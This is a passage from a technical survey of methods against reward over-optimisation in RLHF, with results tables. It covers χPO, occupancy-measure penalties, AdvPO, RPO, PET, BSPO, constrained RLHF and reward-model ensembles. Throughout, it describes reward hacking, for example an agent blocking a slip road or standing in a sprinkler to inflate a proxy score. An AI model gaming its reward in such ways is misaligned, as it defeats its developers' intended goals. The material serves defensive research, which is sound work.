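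In the same example, DPO makes every response in the dataset less likely. Huang and colleagues prove that the common correction, which adds a term for the preferred responses, doesn't give the one-policy guarantee either, unless the set of possible policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

The theory assumes that the labelled responses come from the reference policy, so it doesn't address a reference that differs from the data. The ideal β depends on the coverage of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, because the method learns only from which response was chosen. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) remove that factor by also using ratings of how much better one response is than the other, and they mention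 that chi-squared could replace KL in their method. The guarantee also requires each response to have a single underlying score. If preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee.

### The summarisation results

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates, averaged over three random seeds, were:

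| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated a small β and long training far better than DPO did. But the best results of the two methods, 56.5 and 55.8 per cent, are within the noise. χPO also imposes a stronger penalty at any given β, since it adds the chi-squared term to the KL term that DPO already has, and its policies did stay closer to the reference. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is harder to misconfigure. It doesn't establish that χPO gives better summaries than a well-tuned DPO run at the same KL divergence, and χPO itself still declined after four passes at β = 0.05.

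### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a definition of reward hacking and arrive at the chi-squared divergence. They count a proxy reward as reasonable if it has a positive correlation c with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes proxies that were never any good, and it doesn't count a mediocre improvement over the reference policy as hacking.

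A high correlation does little to prevent over-optimisation. In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.93 because the proxy scores 99.9 per cent of the reference policy's responses correctly, but the policy that maximises the proxy always gives C, the worst response.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/c) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) × χ²) ]

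Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and the two σ are the standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − c², then uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to bound how much a policy can increase the remainder.

In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.74 for the chi-squared optimum, and the actual value is 0.86. For the KL optimum, the bound is −0.77 and the actual value is −0.75. The bound is nearly exact there because the policy moved away from the reference almost entirely in the direction of the proxy's error.

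The bound suggests maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − c²), so the penalty grows as the correlation weakens. With the true value of c, a policy trained on this objective would put 3.7 per cent on C in the example and reach a true reward of 0.93. However, a developer doesn't know c, because calculating it requires the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* shows that a proxy with a small mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour must have a high correlation, but that error must also be estimated from labels.

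The right-hand side of the bound is zero for the reference policy, so the best policy under the objective never does worse than the reference, though it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and penalty.

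### Visited states instead of actions

In tasks with many steps, a policy can choose almost the same actions as the reference and still end up in very different situations. Suppose the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a good state at each step and can't return. A policy with a 2 per cent chance of leaving differs by only 0.004 nats per step, but it stays for 50 steps on average instead of 100. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between actions, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

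They therefore penalise the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies have no simple formula, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the policy's visits from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the log ratio of the two frequencies. The algorithm converts this estimate into a penalty on the reward, updates the policy with PPO, then retrains the discriminator.

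The tests covered four simulated tasks and one language-model task:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, an autonomous car blocked the slip road so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of some lockdown decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
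- In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered.
- In the language-model task, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward.

The median true reward over five seeds, with the best coefficient for each penalty, was:

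| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Grid world | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
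| Chi-squared, visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

For glucose control, switching from actions to visited states accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the choice of divergence hardly matters. In the grid world, the improvement comes from the two changes together. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on visited states alone gave the best result, −10.24, ahead of chi-squared. Results also depended critically on the coefficient. In traffic control, halving it from 0.00002 to 0.00001 lowered the median for chi-squared over visited states and actions from −1.35 to −54.35 thousand.

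The language-model task has no separate results for visited states because a chatbot that answers a single prompt takes only one action, the whole response. In that case, penalising actions and penalising visited states are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

For the language model, the chi-squared policies earned only slightly more gold reward than the KL policies, but their results varied less. GPT-4o-mini preferred the chi-squared policies to the reference in 52.0 to 54.0 per cent of comparisons across the five seeds. For the KL policies, the range was 11.9 to 53.8 per cent, because one run hacked the reward.

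This comparison may overstate the benefit of chi-squared. The team added both penalties directly to the loss and used the variance-reduced estimate for the KL version. Tang and Munos showed that this estimate gives the gradient of the swapped KL divergence, which is a weaker penalty. The same calculation for the chi-squared version gives the swapped KL gradient plus the gradient of half the chi-squared divergence. So the experiment shows that adding chi-squared to a weak penalty helps, but it doesn't show how chi-squared compares with a KL penalty in the reward.

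### Choosing among samples

The same penalties apply when a developer draws several responses and picks one, without further training. Picking a response with probability proportional to exp(reward/β) approximates the KL optimum, and best-of-n is the limit as β approaches zero. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) uses the chi-squared optimum instead. Hsu and colleagues describe this method, inference-time pessimism, as weighting the samples linearly by reward, with a weight of zero below a threshold.

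With 1,000 samples in the three-response example, best-of-n returns C whenever C appears, which happens 63 per cent of the time, and its average true reward is −0.26. Choosing with the chi-squared weights at β = 0.5 returns C about 1 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples makes best-of-n worse, but it only brings the weighted choice closer to its fixed target.

Linear weights can also waste good samples. If the reward model is reliable, a developer who pays for 1,000 responses wants the best one, not one that is merely more likely to be good. Hsu and colleagues' method, Best-of-Tails, therefore adjusts its caution to each prompt. It uses the Tsallis divergence, a family with a parameter α that includes KL at α = 1 and chi-squared at α = 2. The corresponding weights follow a generalised exponential:

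[ 1 + (α − 1) z ]^(1/(α − 1))

Here z is the reward divided by the coefficient, after subtracting a constant, and the weight is zero if the bracket is negative. At z = 10, the weight is 22,000 for α = 1, 36 for α = 1.5 and 11 for α = 2.

To set α, the method estimates how common scores near the maximum of 1 are among a prompt's samples. Hsu and colleagues model the probability of scoring within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.1, only one response in ten billion scores above 0.9, while with κ = 5, 63 per cent do. Their analysis favours chi-squared-like weights when many responses score near the maximum, and weights close to best-of-n when few do, because cautious weights would then seldom pick an exceptional response. They report that Best-of-Tails did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tests.

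You can't tell from the spread of scores whether the highest ones are right. In the three-response example, top scores are very rare, so the rule would move closer to best-of-n and return C more often. The analysis includes the reward model's error only as an average over the reference policy's responses, and C contributes little to that average.

### What strictness costs

A chi-squared penalty makes it hard to learn responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Making a one-in-a-million response the usual answer raises the KL divergence to 13.8 nats but the chi-squared divergence to about a million. If the reward is reliable for such responses, as when a program checks the answer, a penalty strong enough to matter would block most of the improvement that training could achieve.

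Long responses make the problem worse, because the density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If the policy makes every token 5 per cent more likely than the reference does, the ratio is 131 after 100 tokens and about 39 billion after 500, while the KL divergence grows only from 4.9 to 24.4 nats. A coefficient that suits short answers could therefore prevent almost any change to long ones. Penalising each token separately would avoid such extreme numbers, but the guarantees above for language models apply to whole responses.

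The chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate from samples. In the power-law example, almost all of the divergence comes from one in 1,000 of the policy's responses. A batch of 500 responses contains no such response 61 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then about zero. If the batch contains one, the estimate is two million, twice the true value. Laidlaw and colleagues encountered this instability in the four simulated tasks. They discarded the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end when estimating the divergence, and capped the penalty on any single step. The cap keeps training stable, but it also limits the penalty on the rare, extreme behaviour that chi-squared is supposed to prevent.

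## How can one reward model be made cautious where its data are thin?

A chi-squared penalty restricts every response that the reference policy rarely gives, including good ones. A more selective approach uses the labelled comparisons to identify where the reward rests on little evidence, and lowers the reward or blocks the policy only there. An ensemble identifies these areas by comparing the scores of several reward models, but a single reward model and its training data can also be used to identify them.

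### The lowest reward that fits the comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a simple case in which each pair of prompt x and response y is described by a fixed list of d numbers, the features φ(x, y). It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ · φ(x, y), and that only the weights θ are unknown. For a language model, the features are usually what the network produces just before its last layer.

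Ordinary reward modelling finds the weights θ̂ that make the labellers' choices most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. Some weights are much easier to estimate than others. If the two responses in a pair often differ in length, the data contain plenty of information about the weight on length. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight could be anything. The matrix Σ measures this information. It is the average of v vᵀ over the labelled pairs, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

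√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here θ* denotes the true weights, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The weights that satisfy this bound form a confidence set around θ̂, which is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others.

Pessimistic maximum likelihood judges a policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in this set would give it. For a single response, let v be the difference between its features and those of a fixed comparison response, and write c for the right-hand side of the bound. The lowest possible lead over the comparison response is then

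θ̂ · v − c × √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have fitted rewards of 0, 1 and 5. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy, about 479 would compare A with B, and only two would compare C with either. If each response has its own feature, the square root is therefore 1.4 for B's lead over A and 22.4 for C's. With c = 0.27, which makes the set just wide enough to include the true rewards, B's lowest lead over A is 0.61 and C's is −1.04. A cautious policy would choose B, although C's fitted reward is five times as high.

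Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the data cover good responses well enough, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). For any number of comparisons above one, they also construct cases in which simply maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 points on average. The fitted weights converge in both cases, but maximisation selects the responses for which they are least accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularising the policy during training, as InstructGPT did, is one way to introduce such pessimism.

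The assumption most likely to fail is that the reward is linear in known features. If no feature distinguishes a real citation from an invented one, more comparisons shrink the confidence set around weights that score citations wrongly, so the estimated uncertainty falls but the errors remain. The theory also keeps the features fixed, whereas InstructGPT's reward-model training changed them.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

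*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* applies the same idea to PPO training. Its method, AdvPO, uses an existing reward model, its comparison data and a set of reference responses. The reward model's last layer multiplies an embedding e(x, y), a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, by a list of weights ŵ. AdvPO treats only the weights as uncertain. It assumes the embedding is reliable because it comes mostly from pretraining on a large amount of text.

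The program runs the reward model over the labelled responses once and builds the matrix

M = λI + sum of e(x, y) e(x, y)ᵀ over all preferred and rejected responses

where λI is a small constant added to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse. The uncertainty of a new response is

U(x, y) = b × √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) )

where b sets the size of the confidence set. U is small if the embedding resembles those in the training data and large if it points in an unfamiliar direction. Since the program computes M⁻¹ in advance, each new response requires only one extra calculation, with a cost that grows as the square of the embedding's length. There is no second reward model to train or run.

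One could simply subtract U from the reward of each response. AdvPO instead solves a max-min problem, in which the policy has to do well under the least favourable weights in the confidence set:

maximise over π the minimum over w of [ average of w · e over the policy's responses − average of w · e over the reference responses ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Write g for the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of the reference responses. The minimum has an exact solution, ŵ · g − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), so training doesn't need a separate search for the worst weights. In practice, the program subtracts this amount from the reward of each response:

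b × e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ g / √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

The reduction is largest for responses that push the policy's average further in the unfamiliar direction it has already taken.

AdvPO is less pessimistic than a separate penalty on each response because it has to apply the same set of weights to all responses. If two equally common responses have embeddings that differ from the reference average by equal and opposite amounts, separate penalties would lower both rewards. But any weights that overrate one response underrate the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the policy's average reward and AdvPO applies no net penalty.

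The reference responses keep the method from becoming too pessimistic. They can be any acceptable answers, such as the preferred response to each prompt in the data, but their quality affects how much they help. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with them beat one trained without them in 74 per cent of comparisons and lost in 17 per cent. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the reference answers varied more in quality, it won 36.5 per cent and lost 30.5 per cent.

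The theory behind U assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a further constant error that the method omits. It is also not known how large b should be. If b is too small, the set may exclude the true weights, and if it is too large, the policy can't learn much. The AdvPO team therefore tried four values of b², from 1 to 15, and looked for one that stopped the uncertainty from rising late in training while giving a high validation reward. After this tuning, the set no longer has a known probability of containing the true weights.

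M could also hide some errors because, unlike Zhu and colleagues' Σ, it counts the embedding of each response separately rather than only the differences within pairs. If every labelled response is in English, the comparisons don't show what weight the reward model should put on English. M would still make that weight look well measured, because the feature appears in every response. A policy that switched to another language could then exploit an error that adds little to U. Despite these gaps, AdvPO did better than small ensembles in its developers' own tests.

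### How a worst-case reward becomes an imitation loss

Building a confidence set requires a formula for the uncertainty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid this by considering every reward function that the model can represent and giving each one a cost for fitting the comparisons badly. For a policy π and a candidate reward r, the objective is

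η × [ average of r under π − average of r under a baseline − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + preference loss of r

The baseline is a set of responses that the data cover well, such as the preferred ones. The reward that minimises this sum scores the policy as low, relative to the baseline, as the comparisons plausibly allow. Training then looks for the policy that makes this minimum sum as high as possible. A larger η makes the reward more pessimistic, because it puts less relative weight on fitting the comparisons.

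This looks as though it would require training a policy and a reward model against each other, but the formula for the KL-penalised optimum turns it into a single loss:

1. Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, so one can find the best policy for each reward first. This is the familiar optimum, π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).
2. At that optimum, the average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). What remains to minimise is η × [ β log Z(x) − average of r under the baseline ] + preference loss of r.
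3. Replacing r with DPO's formula for the reward in terms of the policy cancels the two terms in log Z(x).
4. The preference loss becomes the DPO loss, and the pessimistic term becomes −ηβ × average over baseline responses of log π_r(y | x), plus a constant.

The last expression is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, so Liu and colleagues' method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), is DPO plus an imitation term. Many developers already add such a term to DPO, and this derivation explains why it acts as a form of pessimism. Making the baseline responses more likely raises their implied reward relative to all other responses, including those no one has compared.

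Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 per cent, and the only label prefers the best response to the middling one. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the middling response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the best and worst responses half the time each minimises it. Adding an imitation term for the preferred response makes it optimal to give the best response every time. Changing β in DPO wouldn't achieve this, because β affects only how strongly each labelled pair pulls on the policy, while the imitation term adds a pull in a different direction.

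Liu and colleagues tested RPO by following the training recipes of two open 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, but replacing DPO with the RPO loss. They report that the preferred responses lost less probability than under DPO, and that RPO did better than DPO on prompts like those in the training data and on two standard chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Other teams have had mixed results comparing RPO with DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that Alpaca-7B beat the original model in 70.6 per cent of comparisons when trained with RPO and 65.9 per cent when trained with DPO. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO did better with a 1-billion-parameter model. A language-model judge preferred RPO's summaries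 of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 34.0 per cent of the time, and DPO's 38.8 per cent of the time. At continuing film reviews in a positive tone, RPO scored 93.5 and DPO 95.0.

RPO depends on good baseline responses. If the preferred response in each pair is only the better of two poor ones, the imitation term pushes the policy towards poor responses. The equivalence between the worst-case objective and the simple loss is also uncertain in practice, because it depends on exchanging the maximum and the minimum.

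### Lowering the scores that best-of-n selects

Xu and colleagues also start from a worst-case reward, but they keep a separate reward model and leave out the KL penalty. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), takes a trained reward model, its comparison data and a supervised model, and returns a reward model with lower scores for responses that the original probably overrates. It works as follows:

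1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt in a batch from the supervised model, and keep the one with the highest current score.
2. Compute the loss: the average score of the selected responses, minus the average score of the reference policy's responses, plus 10 times the preference loss.
3. Adjust the reward model slightly to reduce this loss, then repeat from the first step with the new scores.
4. After enough rounds, freeze the reward model and use it to train the policy.

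The first two parts of the loss lower the scores of whatever best-of-64 currently favours, while the preference loss counteracts any reduction that would contradict the labels. In the three-response example, C appears in about 6 per cent of batches of 64, and best-of-64 selects it each time. The update then lowers C's score, and the preference loss does little to counteract this because only two comparisons in a thousand involve C. The update also pushes B's score down when best-of-64 selects B, but the preference loss keeps it from falling because hundreds of comparisons pair B with A.

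Training two models against each other is often unstable. PET avoids this by using best-of-n sampling instead of training an opposing policy. Among all policies that select one of n samples using some reward model, the one that uses r itself has the highest average r, so PET only has to draw samples and score them with r.

Xu and colleagues claim that a policy can then maximise the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. They tested this on Reddit summaries, with Pythia models of 1 billion parameters for both the policy and the reward. An open 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, judged each summary against the one a person had written. The results for PPO were:

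| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic reward produced the highest win rate in the table. That policy moved more than 100 nats from the reference, so a large KL divergence doesn't by itself mean quality has fallen. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward made the result worse, which suggests the combination was too cautious.

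The results don't show that PET produces better summaries than an ordinary KL penalty. The two best win rates differ by only 0.6 points, and each would have a standard error of about 1.5 points even with 1,000 test prompts. PET's policy won between 50.1 and 72.0 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, depending on the alternative, so it was roughly level with the strongest one.

The gain was clearer when Xu and colleagues used best-of-n to choose the final summaries. With n between 16 and 128, the pessimistic reward gave win rates of 36.6 to 39.2 per cent, compared with 28.4 to 34.2 per cent for the ordinary one. On the film reviews, PET scored 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. But the scores came from the same model that had supplied the preference labels, and they measured only how positive the continuation was, so a policy that wrote repetitive praise could also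 score highly.

The theorem guarantees that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, but this guarantee does not extend to the PPO experiment. Best-of-64 stays within 3.2 nats of the model it samples from, whereas the PPO policy ended at 114. An overrated response with a probability of one in a million has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing among 64 samples, so PET would rarely lower its score directly. PPO could still reach it through many small updates. The experiment suggests that the lower scores carry over to such responses to some extent, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

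The theorem also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. Its bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible score. At R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the bound would be useful only with a very large number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on a few tasks, with a fixed set of comparisons.

### Blocking tokens outside the data

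Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), tries to keep the policy from writing text unlike the reward model's training data, rather than estimating how wrong the reward might be. To recognise such text, the reward model keeps the language model's next-token output alongside the score. While it learns to score the labelled responses, it also learns to predict each next token in them. The extra output hardly changed the accuracy of the scores and takes little compute to run.

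A token counts as supported if this model gives it a probability above 0.0001 at that point in the response. In theory the threshold would be zero, but a language model gives almost every token some small probability.

The restriction works through the *critic*, a second network that PPO uses to forecast the final score from a partial response. PPO makes a token more likely if the forecast after it is higher than the average forecast over the policy's possible choices. BSPO trains the critic normally after a supported token, but after an unsupported one it sets the critic's target to a fixed value below any real score (−15 in the main experiments).

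Suppose the policy chooses one token 99 per cent of the time, with a forecast of 1, and another token 1 per cent of the time, with an inflated forecast of 5. The average forecast is 1.04, so PPO would reinforce the second token. If that token is unsupported, BSPO changes its forecast to −15. The average falls to 0.84, so PPO reinforces the first token instead.

The example also shows that supported text can lose some value at first, because the policy might still continue it with an unsupported token. Dai and colleagues prove that once the policy stops producing such tokens, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary training. In the idealised version of the algorithm, the policy keeps improving until it reaches the highest proxy reward possible with supported tokens alone.

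To check whether support predicts accuracy, the team collected responses from three ordinary PPO runs and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 per cent of pairs with supported responses, but on only 58 to 62 per cent of pairs with unsupported responses. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of the gap may reflect longer optimisation against the proxy, which would reduce the proxy's accuracy even on familiar text.

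BSPO relies on the detector to recognise unfamiliar text and on the reward being accurate for everything the detector lets through. If response C were a single token with a probability of 0.001 in the data, it would be at ten times the threshold. BSPO would then leave its inflated score unchanged, and the best supported policy would always return C.

Checking one token at a time can also miss strange responses made of ordinary tokens. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, for example, a token-level detector might flag only the silent teacher's first few empty turns. Conversely, a rare name or technical term could fall below the threshold even when it is the right answer.

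BSPO's threshold mattered little between 0.0001 and 0.000001, but learning was slower at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues note that BSPO assumes the reward model has learned the preferences in its data well. They also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response. In their tests, BSPO avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty did, and outperformed ensembles.

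### Stopping at a measured score

Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), measures when a reward stops being useful. The developer trains a policy on the reward without a KL penalty and plots a trusted evaluation score against the proxy reward. The proxy reward at which the evaluation score peaks becomes the threshold. The developer then trains a new policy until it reaches this threshold, while keeping it as close as possible to the reference policy.

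Dai and colleagues describe the variant that performed best in the original work, which holds each reward at its threshold. With a single reward, PPO's training signal is

(1 − μ) × signal for staying near the reference + μ × signal for raising the reward

The weight μ rises while the average reward is below the threshold and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, and training then lowers the reward. With several rewards, each has its own threshold and weight, so one reward can stop rising while training continues to raise another. The original experiments used several rule-based rewards, but Dai and colleagues adapted the method to a single learned reward model.

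In that single-reward case, setting a threshold amounts to choosing the strength of a KL penalty, because the policy that reaches a given average reward with the smallest KL divergence is the ordinary KL-penalised optimum for some β. In the three-response example, the true reward under a KL penalty peaks at β = 1.3, where the average proxy reward is 0.73. Constrained RLHF with a threshold of 0.73 would aim for the same policy. It lets us choose the strength of the penalty from measurements.

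A threshold measured in one run may not be valid in the next, because very different policies can have the same proxy reward. Giving B 73 per cent of the time and A otherwise yields 0.73 in both proxy and true reward. Giving C about 15 per cent of the time and A otherwise yields the same proxy reward but a true reward of −0.15. Dai and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. They measured the threshold several times and used the most cautious value. Training kept the proxy reward close to that value, but the gold reward kept changing. Adjusting the weight during training also made the runs less stable.

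To find the threshold, a developer needs a trusted score and at least one run that continues past that score's peak. Without a gold reward model, people must judge outputs throughout each run, and the developer might need to repeat the work after changing the reward model or the policy.

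## How do reward-model ensembles work, and which errors do they miss?

An ensemble replaces the single reward model with several. The developer trains them for the same task, scores each response with all of them and combines the scores into one reward. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should get an ordinary score from the others.

The models in an ensemble differ because training is partly random. Coste and colleagues train every member on the same comparisons with the same settings but a different random seed, which changes the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They don't split the data between members, because a reward model trained on fewer comparisons is less accurate. Their ensembles usually have five members, and adding the fifth made little difference.

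### Combining the scores

Write r₁ to r_k for the scores that k models give to one response, and r̄ for their mean. Coste and colleagues compare three rules:

- mean optimisation: r̄
- worst-case optimisation (WCO): the lowest of r₁, ..., r_k
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO): r̄ − λ × average of (rᵢ − r̄)²

The average in the last rule is the variance of the scores, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation.

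The three-response example shows how the rules differ. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −1, but the proxy scores the rare response C at 5. Suppose that five models all score A and B correctly, four of them score C at 5, and the fifth scores it at −1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, the optimal policies are:

| Reward | Combined score of C | Share of C in the policy | Average true reward |
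|---|---|---|---|
| One model that overrates C | 5 | 86% | −0.75 |
| Median | 5 | 86% | −0.75 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 36% | 0.17 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.82 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 0.83 |
| WCO | −1 | 0.004% | 0.83 |

When the other models overrate a response, a low score from one model is enough to lower the minimum. The median stays high, and the mean falls only partway. UWO's result depends on λ, the weight on its variance penalty. At λ = 0.1, C would keep a score of 3.2 and make up 15 per cent of the policy's responses.

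If all five models score C at 5, the variance is zero, so UWO subtracts nothing and every rule returns 5. The policy then gives C 86 per cent of the time, as it would with one model.

The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistake. If each model independently had an 80 per cent chance of overrating C, the chance that every member overrated it would be 33 per cent in an ensemble of five and 11 per cent in an ensemble of ten. If the models overrate C for the same reason, adding members doesn't help.

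Conservative scoring can also reject a good response when one model wrongly scores it low. Suppose four models correctly score B at 1 and the fifth scores it at −1. WCO then ranks B below A, so the policy loses a real improvement. UWO with λ = 0.5 still scores B at 0.28, above A.

### Giving every model the same zero

The zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so each ensemble member can have a different one for each prompt. This doesn't matter when using a single model or averaging the members' scores, but it can badly distort the results of other rules for combining scores.

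Suppose one reward model scores responses A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5. A second model is right about all three except that it adds 10 to every score, so it gives 10, 11 and 9. The minimum for each response is then the first model's score, and the second model's correct ranking of C below A and B has no effect. UWO does even worse because it mainly penalises A and B, on which the models agree apart from the offset. The variance is 25 for each of them but only 4 for C. If 10 is first subtracted from the second model's scores, the minimum for C is −1, the correct score.

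Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero during training by adding a small penalty to the preference loss:

0.01 × (score of preferred response + score of rejected response)²

If the labels imply a one-point difference, the penalty pushes the two scores towards 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also warns that without some correction, a large standard deviation between members' scores may reflect only their arbitrary constants. Models trained on a label for each response, such as "supported by the source" or "not supported", already have a fixed zero.

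### How much reward models differ

If only the last stage is retrained, all the ensemble members start from the same pretrained language model. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (base, with 220 million parameters; large, with 770 million; and XL, with 3 billion), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. A *pretrain ensemble* combines five models with different pretraining seeds, and a *fine-tune ensemble* combines five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

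The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source article. The first two used human preference labels instead of labels from a gold model. To evaluate the results, the team trained a larger reward model, T5-XXL, on the same data. They also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model not trained on the preference data, to compare responses.

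The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At XL size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed when the team used them to select responses. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two XL models with different pretraining seeds chose the same one 40 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two with the same pretraining seed.

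The reward models also scored their own choices higher than other models did. When an XL model picked the best of 64 summaries, its score for that summary was 2.21 points higher than for a random one. The average gain was 1.96 points under models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 under models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappears under a model from a different pretraining run, but a fine-tune ensemble would detect less than half of that difference. Training a policy against one model widened the disagreement, especially with a small β.

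*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which summaries people should label next, and found no significant benefit on human data. On synthetic data, disagreement predicted the model's errors moderately well, and better in larger ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the ensemble members shared a pretrained model. This may explain the lack of benefit on human data.

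### Gains in best-of-n and reinforcement learning

With best-of-n, both kinds of ensemble beat single models at every size. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected response above one from the supervised model, using the mean of the five scores:

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
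| | Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | Base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | Large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

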